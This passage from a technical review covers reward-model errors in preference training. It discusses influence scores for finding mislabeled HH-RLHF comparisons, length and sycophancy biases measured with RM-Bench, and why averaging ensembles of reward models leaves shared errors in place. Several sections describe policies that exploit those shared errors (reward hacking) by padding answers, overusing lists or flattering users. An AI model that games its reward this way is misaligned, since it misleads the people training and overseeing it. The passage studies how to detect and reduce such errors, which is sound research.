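H⁻¹ ≈ (1/(nλ)) Σ ( I − vvᵀ / (λ + vᵀv) )

Here v is the gradient for one of the n training comparisons and λ is a small constant. The term for each comparison, divided by λ, is the exact inverse of vvᵀ + λI. DataInf averages these inverses, whereas the exact calculation averages the matrices first and then inverts the result. The two answers can be quite different. If half the comparisons have a gradient of length 1 along some direction, the others have none, and λ is 0.1, the exact figure for that direction is 1.7 and the approximate one is 5.5. The advantage of DataInf is that it needs only inner products between gradients.

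Gradients can be heavily compressed while roughly preserving their inner products. Min and colleagues shuffled the entries of each gradient, gave them random signs and added them up in 65,536 groups, which shrank a gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The resulting influence scores had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with DataInf's scores, which were computed without compression. The compression makes the method practical for large datasets, but the correlation doesn't establish how close either set of scores is to the exact influence.

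### Searching for mistaken labels in HH-RLHF

To test whether influence scores can find labeling mistakes, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. In another set of 15,000, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic response, the one that flattered or agreed with the user more. They trained a reward model on each set and ranked the comparisons by influence score.

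The validation set for length consisted of 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response, and the one for sycophancy consisted of 171 in which they had preferred the less sycophantic response. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped comparison ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one, which would be 0.5 if the ranking were random.

| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
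|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from validation data (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from nearest validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores also found more of the flips than GPT-4o did when it was asked which response was more helpful. The difference was 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

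Still, most flagged comparisons were not flips. To catch 80% of the length flips, a developer would have to flag about 5,500 comparisons, of which 14% would be flips. For sycophancy, the share would be about 6%. Some of the other flagged comparisons may be mistakes that were already in HH-RLHF.

The comparison with the other methods is also a little unfair, because the validation set gives the influence method information about which errors to look for. A rule that flagged every comparison won by the longer response would catch all the length flips. Based on the share of such comparisons in the data, this rule would reach an AUC of roughly 0.64 to 0.70, better than every alternative in the table. The influence method's 0.80 is still better, but by a smaller margin than over the alternatives in the table.

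Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original labels, with no planted flips. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 comparisons with the highest influence scores for length, mixed with 100 random ones, without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with the original label in 47 of the flagged comparisons and 13 of the random ones. The figures for sycophancy were 55 and 33. This is the most direct evidence that influence scores can find real mistakes. But the judges agreed with the original label in 38 of the comparisons flagged for length, so deleting all 100 would discard many good labels.

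Correcting the flagged labels made the reward model less likely to favor sycophantic responses. After Min and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring 6.26% of labels in the sycophancy experiment, accuracy rose from 56% to 72% on validation pairs where the less sycophantic response was better and fell from 74% to 68% on pairs where the more sycophantic one was better. The gain is probably overstated, because they also used the first set of pairs to choose which labels to flip.

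The corresponding figures for length are hard to interpret. Accuracy on the pairs with a shorter winner rose from 50% to 64%, but the model trained on the original labels was right on 49% of all the validation pairs, no better than guessing. Oddly, the model trained on labels flipped towards length did worse when the longer response was better (45%) than when the shorter one was (50%).

### The choice of validation set

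When Min and colleagues replaced the length validation set with comparisons that the longer response had won, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202. Reversing the first ranking would have given 0.200, so the method still sorted the comparisons nearly as well as before, but it put the flipped ones at the helpful end of the ranking.

A developer who draws validation comparisons from the same annotators could make this mistake without noticing. If those annotators usually preferred padded answers, the validation set would mostly reward padding, and mistaken comparisons that favour it would look helpful. Someone has to suspect the feature first and then collect trustworthy labels that go against it. About 50 such comparisons were enough for length and 100 for sycophancy, but they have to resemble the training data. With 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response was better, the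 AUC for length was only 0.620.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used a validation set that didn't target any particular feature. They trained a small reward model on about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries of online posts, without including the posts, and scored each comparison by its average influence on 100 random validation pairs. Instead of DataInf, they used the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹ times a gradient in successive steps without building the matrix. Accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points after they removed the 10% of comparisons with the most harmful scores and retrained the model. They acknowledge that, with 1,000 test pairs, a gain of this size could be due to chance.

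Their comparison with gradient similarity, a simpler score, is more informative. Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and measures only whether a training comparison and a validation pair push the model in the same direction. It was better than the influence function at finding helpful comparisons. Removing the 30% it rated most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, compared with about 56% for the influence function. At finding harmful comparisons, it did about as well as random removal. This may be because, in the fixed-feature formula, the damage from a wrong label depends on how many other comparisons test the same direction, and only the Hessian contains that information.

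### Comparing reward models with people

Another way to look for a feature that a reward model overvalues is to change only that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

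The four reward models in the study had all trained on the Skywork collection. They preferred answers with lists in 89.5% of pairs, their strongest preference, but people liked the lists about as much. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. For answers with jargon, the figures were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. A strong preference for a feature is thus not an error in itself, and without the human judgements, lists would have looked like the worst problem.

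Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than 50%. If a model favoured jargon 47.5% of the time and people independently favoured it 20.9% of the time, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs. So the models favoured jargon too often and also poorly predicted when people would find it appropriate.

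Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in 2,500 of the training comparisons. Besides the 65.5% figure for lists, they found that when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. That win rate justifies a bonus for jargon of only about 0.18, but a small bonus can determine which answer scores higher when two are otherwise nearly the same, as with the planted formatting. Averaged over the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

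The link to the training data is weaker for length and vagueness. For these features, the correlation in the training labels was about the same as in people's judgements of the rewritten pairs, so the labels in this sample do not obviously favour padded or vague answers. The reward model's preference for such answers may come from the pretrained language model, or from other features that occur alongside length. Only retraining on altered labels could identify the cause.

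As a remedy, they made new training comparisons by taking pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewriting the losing response to add it, and keeping the label. Each new comparison pushes the feature's weight down. Training on 500 to 1,000 comparisons per feature, including some ordinary ones for balance, had these effects, in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the model prefers it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
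|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. The models already matched people on lists and rewarded sycophancy slightly less than people did, so reducing those weights could only move them further from human judgement. Scores on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, barely changed, and they reflected neither the original problem nor the repair.

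### Why overall accuracy can hide the error

*RM-Bench* (2024) introduced a test that separates quality from style. Each response comes in a short version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with formatting. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy group, the styles match in the Normal group, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard group. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model at the time, averaged 70.1% accuracy but scored 46.6% on Hard, worse than guessing.

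*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer example. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen3-4B scored 91.3% on Easy, 74.4% on Normal and 41.3% on Hard, for an average of 69.0%.

A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose quality alone gives the correct answer an average margin of 1, and the margin follows a logistic distribution across pairs, so it is positive in 73% of them. If the more elaborate style also earns a bonus of 1.3, accuracy rises to 91% on Easy, falls to 43% on Hard, and stays at 73% on Normal. Average accuracy falls only from 73% to 69%, because the bonus corrects many errors on Easy while causing others on Hard.

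In ordinary test data, the same bonus can raise accuracy. If the better answer has the more elaborate style in 80% of pairs and the plainer style in the rest, the biased model scores 81% and the unbiased one 73%, so a developer choosing between them by held-out accuracy would pick the biased one. If the annotators who label the held-out data wrongly prefer lists, their mistakes count as correct answers in the test. When they choose the list in 40 of 50 comparisons where it is the worse answer, a model that always picks the list scores 80% on those pairs, and one that always picks the better answer scores 20%.

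New prompts solve a different problem, which is that developers may train on prompts that also appear in a test. This happened with the first version of the Skywork data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the second version of the data left out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In most categories, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones. The best of more than 100 models averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

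Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on the new version of RewardBench than on the original. Much of that drop may come from the format, so it is weaker evidence of failure on new prompts than it first appears. The original mostly tests pairs, while the new version mostly requires a model to score the right answer above three wrong ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% on the original and 73.1% on the new version. A model that beats each of three wrong answers 92.5% of the time, independently, beats all three only 79% of the time. The format could therefore account for about 13 of the 19 points, or fewer if the model's errors tend to occur together.

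Later benchmarks vary other things. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, rankings stayed consistent across paraphrased prompts about 60% of the time for several models and less than 2% for others. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify the answer that suits a particular user, and the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored no higher than 76% in any subject area. Low scores on either benchmark could have many causes. To expose an error tied to one feature, a test has to vary that feature separately from quality, as RM-Bench does with style, and report the results for each combination.

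### From a failed test to the training data

Liu and colleagues used this kind of test during training. They made copies of winning responses with plainer formatting, fewer stock phrases or less padding, and measured how far each change moved the margin and whether it reversed the ranking. They then gave less weight to comparisons whose margins depended heavily on such details. Accuracy on Hard rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, with almost no loss on Easy. When they calculated these weights only once, before training, accuracy on Hard fell to 38.5%. The comparisons that strengthen a shortcut evidently change as the model learns, so a list of suspect comparisons can go out of date.

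Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, traced a reward model's results on RM-Bench back to its training data. The model, built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on Skywork comparisons, scored 77.4% on RewardBench 2 but 42.4% on RM-Bench Hard. They sampled many slightly altered versions of its weights and recorded the loss of each version on every training comparison and on each part of RM-Bench. If the versions that fit a particular comparison better tend to do worse on Hard, giving that comparison more weight in training should lower accuracy on Hard. The measure of this relationship, called a susceptibility, is closely related to an influence score but needs no inverse Hessian.

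They used the susceptibilities to reweight every comparison, aiming to improve results on Hard and worsen them on Easy, and then retrained.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |

Hard accuracy rose by 14 points, but the reward model became much worse at recognising when a prompt that sounds dangerous deserves an answer. The average hardly moved, so it would have revealed neither change. The gain on Hard is less surprising because RM-Bench itself supplied the targets for the new weights. Wang and colleagues traced most of the loss to a small class of training comparisons that the new weights had singled out, and confirmed this with an ablation, a further experiment that changed how training treated those comparisons. The other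 tracing studies mostly lack this step, and until someone retrains the model, a high influence score or a correlation identifies only a possible cause.

Weights calculated on the nine-billion-parameter model also reduced the style bias of Gemma 2 models with two and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced that of Llama 3.1 8B. The same comparisons had pushed all these models towards the same error, even though they differed in size and one came from a different company.

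## Why averaging several reward models leaves shared errors in place

As a safeguard, developers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores, usually by averaging. They hope the models will make different mistakes, so errors that the models share are a problem. If one model overrates a padded answer about mortgages and another underrates it, their errors at least partly cancel in the average. Disagreement between the models should also be a sign that a score is unreliable.

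In an early success for ensembles, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model with seven billion parameters to label comparisons and measure true quality. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models on identical data, varying only the starting values of the head and the order of the comparisons. When they used an ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, the true score was about 30% higher than with a single member, and about 75% higher when they had flipped 25% of the labels at random. With flipped labels, though, plain averaging eventually led to over-optimisation, with the true score falling while the ensemble's own score kept rising. Using the lowest member's score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement avoided this. Going beyond four or five members brought little extra benefit.

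Because those flips were random and the same model supplied both the labels and the final verdict, the experiment contained no systematic labelling error. A year earlier, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had found that disagreement between ensemble members predicted error poorly. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single language model on comparisons between summaries. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which explains 13% of the variation. Using disagreement to choose new pairs for annotation worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they were all built on the same pretrained model.

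### One mistake shifts every member

If the features are fixed and training penalises large weights, the loss for a linear head has a single lowest point, so ensemble members trained on the same comparisons until they reach it would be identical whatever their random seeds. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten reward heads on one frozen language model, so all ten compute their scores from the same feature vectors.

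To keep the members' weights different, developers can penalise each member for moving away from its own random starting weights, as in one of the designs that *RewardUQ* (2026) compares. In the earlier example, the curvature was 24 for quality, with 96 comparisons, and 1 for formatting, with four. With a penalty of strength 1, each member keeps 1/25 of its starting weight on quality, 1/2 on formatting, and all of it on any feature that no comparison tests. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the members' final formatting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.05.

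Flipping one formatting label moves the formatting weight by 0.5 in every member, so the average also moves by 0.5, while the disagreement stays at 0.05. Disagreement in this model depends on which feature differences the comparisons test, not on the labels. The same is true of the penalty that a pessimistic policy applies to untested directions.

Ensemble members also share random mistakes if they all train on the same labels. If 500 randomly flipped labels happen to leave a small weight on lists, all five members will have it. When the whole network trains, the members' features start out the same but can diverge.

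### How much averaging removes

Suppose the error of each of J members has variance σ², and let ρ now stand for the correlation between the errors of two members. The variance of the average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(ē) = σ² ( 1/J + ((J − 1)/J) ρ )

If five reward models each have error variance σ² and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8, the variance of their average error is σ² × (0.2 + 0.64), or 84% of one model's variance. The typical size of the error falls by only 8%. If the errors were independent, averaging would cut the variance to 20% of one model's.

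Dividing σ² by the variance of the average's error gives the effective number of members, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). With J = 5 and ρ = 0.8, this is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more members barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses the same algebra to show that accuracy levels off as more reward models are averaged. Suppose each model scores the better of two responses higher by an average margin of 1, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also 1. One model picks the better response 84% of the time. Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 raises this to 86%, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to 87%. Five models with independent errors would reach 99%.

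*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for policies trained under a KL penalty, the true reward of a policy trained on an ensemble approaches that of a policy trained on the members' long-run average score as the ensemble grows. The gap shrinks like 1/√n for n members. The ensemble ends up as good as a perfect reward model if the long-run average equals true quality, but if every member overrates padding, the policy converges on one that pads. The 1/√n rate guarantees little for small ensembles, since the constant multiplying it can be as large as e^(2R/λ)/λ, where R is the largest score and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. For R = 1 and λ = 0.2, that is about 110,000.

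### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. In the simplest case, member j's error on a response is c + uⱼ, where c is the shared error and uⱼ is specific to that member. If these parts are independent,

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u)

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The shared error c appears only in the first formula. For five members, each with a total error variance of 1:

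| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Effective members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

When the total is fixed, the two middle columns always add up to 1, so the ensemble with the least disagreement has the least accurate average. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would rank the ensembles in the wrong order. Within one ensemble, the developer can still use disagreement to flag responses where member-specific error is unusually large.

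The models' scores must also share a common scale. If their scores for a prompt are offset by different constants, the models seem to disagree even when they rank every response identically. Some developers therefore add a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero.

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can recover the shared error from the scores alone. If h is any function of the responses that averages zero for each prompt, adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged, along with every statistic calculated from them. For example, five reward models might each give the padded answer about exercise a score of 2 and the short answer a score of 1. The padded answer may be better by 1, with no error in any score, or the short answer may be better by 1, with all five margins wrong by 2. Telling these cases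 apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an added assumption about the errors.

Cautious rules, such as using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, also leave shared errors in place. If every member overrates padded answers by 1, the lowest score is also 1 too high, and the penalty subtracts nothing for this error because it doesn't make the members' scores differ.

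### Picking the best of K responses

Search makes the remaining error worse, because a policy that picks the highest score tends to pick responses whose errors are large and positive. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for an ensemble that chooses the best of K responses to a prompt. On average, the ensemble's score for its choice exceeds the true quality by at most

b + √(2v ln K)

Here b is the average constant by which the members misjudge all responses to that prompt, and v is an upper bound on the variance of the average error. Because b is the same for every response, it does not affect which one is chosen. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most 2√(2v ln K).

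If each member's errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and the policy chooses from K = 32 responses, the square-root term is 2.63 for one member, 2.41 for the average of five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 1.18 for the average of five with independent errors. With 62 responses, the term for the five correlated members rises to 2.63, the same as for one member with 32.

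The bound assumes that all members' scores are on a common, calibrated scale and that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. Errors on different responses need not be independent. If the search depends on earlier scores, the assumption about large errors must hold at each step. Reinforcement learning can violate this assumption by moving towards responses that the ensemble misjudges.

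The assumption about large errors matters most for mistakes that spread through a rare feature, because a rare shared error can be large even when the measured variance is small. In the earlier example, a reward model overrated one response in 10,000 by 1, so the error variance was only 0.0001. Putting that variance into the bound for K = 10,000 would suggest an overstatement of at most 0.04, but a sample of that size has a 63% chance of containing a response overrated by 1. The smallest v that satisfies the assumption is about 0.054, over 500 times the variance, and gives a bound of 1.

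Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models. In their most careful test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions with known answers. They tried every combination of five reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. On 120 test problems, the ensemble that averaged all five models' scores chose a correct answer 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The ensemble was right 2.8 percentage points more often than its members were on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also overstated the quality of its choices by 0.107 less, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1. None of the five other ways of choosing or combining scores was clearly more accurate than the plain average.

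In another test, they used a separate Llama reward model as the measure of quality.

| Language model that wrote the responses | Reward models | Effective members | Overstatement | Lost quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four reward models from three families were equivalent to about one and a half independent models. Averaging reduced overstatement by 33% and 46% in the two ensembles, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. The comparison is rough because the larger ensemble also contained different kinds of reward model, and noise in the Llama model's scores would make the estimates of the effective number of independent models too low.

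### New pretraining with the same comparisons

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion about pretraining in an early experiment on shared errors. The team pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to three billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Within each set of 25, the models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries of online posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

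The reward models differed more clearly when choosing among many responses. Given 64 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they didn't, compared with 1.6% by chance. Models also overrated their own picks. Choosing the best of 64 summaries gave the average model a gain of 2.21 by its own scores. When models from the same pretraining run scored those picks, the gain was 89% as large, and when models from other runs scored them, it was 76% as large. The 24% that disappeared is error specific to one model or its pretraining. The 76% that remained combines real improvement with any error that all 25 models share, and their scores cannot separate the two.

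Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models, either from different pretraining runs or from one pretraining run with different fine-tuning seeds. They measured how often a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response above an ordinary one.

| | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
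| Chatbot answers, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles helped much more in reinforcement learning, which moves further from the training data. The next table shows the average score the larger T5 model gave to chatbots trained against the smallest reward models.

| Strength of the KL penalty | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
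| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The best argument for ensembles is that averaging shrinks extrapolation errors. With a weak penalty, the policy reaches responses unlike any in the comparisons, and each member's score for them depends partly on chance differences in its training. In the fixed-feature example, averaging five members reduces the leftover starting weight on an untested feature to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its usual size. With a strong penalty, there is little extrapolation, so averaging helps little.

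Policies trained against the ensemble still exploited errors that all its reward models shared. Chatbots came to format roughly half of their answers as lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. On a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, policies trained against a single member of the ensemble behaved much the same way.

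Not all of these failures come from labels. In the chatbot comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, so the labels give no obvious reason to favour lists. The preference for lists may come from pretraining data or from another feature that lists share. The failures in the summaries fit better with a labelling error that spread. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and reinforcement learning magnified both, though the experiment could not establish whether those preferences were mistakes. The factuality reward models were not trained on comparisons.

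### Different models with the same errors

Recent studies of AI judges have measured how much errors overlap among more varied models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

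In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two Qwen judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed to the panel increased its effective size by only 0.11. Choosing judges from different model families did not reliably help either. On RewardBench, the panel's majority was wrong on 319 items, and removing one cluster of judges with similar errors corrected the majority vote on 150 of those items. Adding judges can make a panel worse if they make the same mistakes as existing members.

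*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model against the average verdict of four evaluators from different families. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy on GSM8K improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. The evaluators were general language models that scored each answer by how likely they were to reply "Yes" when judging it. Models can apparently share exploitable weaknesses without training on the same mistaken comparisons.

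### Which differences could break a shared label error

The reward models in an ensemble can differ in pretraining, model type, data and annotators, but only some of these differences remove the cause of a labelling error. New pretraining changes the feature vectors, and therefore which responses an error spreads to, but it does not change the labels. If annotators consistently favour padding, any model that represents length can learn that preference.

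Combining explicit and implicit reward models might do more, because an explicit model probably spreads a mistake to paraphrases, while an implicit one spreads it to responses that share tokens. The two could then disagree about a paraphrased padded answer, but they would still agree on padded answers close to the original wording. In *BaseReward* (2025), adding a reward model with a different base and text-only training data raised an ensemble's accuracy on text from 80.7% to 82.7%, which offers some support for mixing models. The base and the data changed together, so the result doesn't show which one helped, and the experiment included no deliberately mistaken labels.

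Suppose five members with fixed features each train on a different fifth of the comparisons. One wrong label then affects only one member, but that member has a fifth as many other comparisons to outweigh it, so its weights move about five times as far. The average therefore moves about as far as a single model trained on all the data would. The median, however, would stay largely unchanged, and the disagreement between members would show that something was wrong. Splitting the data doesn't help if annotators favour lists throughout the dataset, because every fifth then has the same bias. Gleave and Irving tested a milder version in which each member trained on a random half of the comparisons, and it did not significantly improve the link between disagreement and error.

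Splitting the data by annotator is more promising for systematic error, provided that annotators have different biases. If each of five groups trains its own member and two groups favour lists, the members will disagree about lists and the median will follow the other three. If four groups favour lists, the median will too. The closest study is *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which fitted eight reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matched the share of annotators who did. The models ranked responses quite differently, and the gains from adding models tapered off at about six. The study aimed to represent real differences of opinion, so it did not test whether such an ensemble exposes mistakes.

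Diversity among the reward models can also conflict with accuracy. *RewardUQ* found that no method of estimating uncertainty was consistently best, and that the starting model and its size mattered most. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from an existing reward model already trained on about 26 million comparisons. Every model in the ensemble then inherits any mistakes in those comparisons.

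Researchers have tested differences in pretraining seed more directly than the other differences, and the ensemble members still shared some failures. None of these experiments put the same systematic labelling error in the training data of every member of one ensemble and of only one member of another. That comparison would show how much of the error each kind of diversity removes.

### Checking scores against outside evidence

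A developer cannot detect an ensemble's shared error from its scores alone and has to compare them with some other measure of quality, such as careful human judgements, an automatic check of a mathematical answer, or a separate reward model. These measures also have errors. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the outside measure looks exactly like shared error, because subtracting one noisy quality score from every member's score puts the same noise into every estimated error.

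Suppose five members have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the outside measure used to estimate those errors has independent noise with a variance of 1. Each estimated error includes the same noise, so the estimated errors have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, and their correlation appears to be 0.5. Averaging the five members then appears to reduce error variance only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent members would. The noise doesn't affect how much the members disagree, because it cancels when we compare them with each other.

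An outside measure that shares the ensemble's error hides it. If a separate reward model overrates padded answers as much as the ensemble's members do, subtracting its scores from theirs cancels the error. Eisenstein and colleagues may have seen this effect. Their larger T5 judge, which was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, detected less over-optimisation than PaLM 2, a language model that was not.

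Two outside measures can remove the independent noise. Afrin and Shihab multiply the two measures' estimates of the error and average the products, instead of squaring the estimate from one measure. The noise averages out if the two measures' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. In a simulation where the average error had a true variance of 0.625, a single measure with noise variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such measures gave 0.623.

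Finding two independent measures is harder. On open-ended prompts, the rankings by a Llama and a Mistral reward model had a correlation of −0.21, so at least one was a poor guide to quality. On GSM8K, exact answers provided one reliable measure, but a guarantee based on 80 pairs of responses was still useless because the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was only 0.017. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

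A developer who already suspects a particular feature needs far less data, because independent noise inflates an estimated variance but doesn't bias an average. Suppose people judge pairs of answers that differ only in padding, and the gap between the ensemble's margin and theirs has a standard deviation of 1. Then 400 pairs give the average gap with a standard error of 0.05. That is small enough to detect a shared shift of 0.5, like the one from the flipped formatting label, as long as the judges don't also prefer padding.
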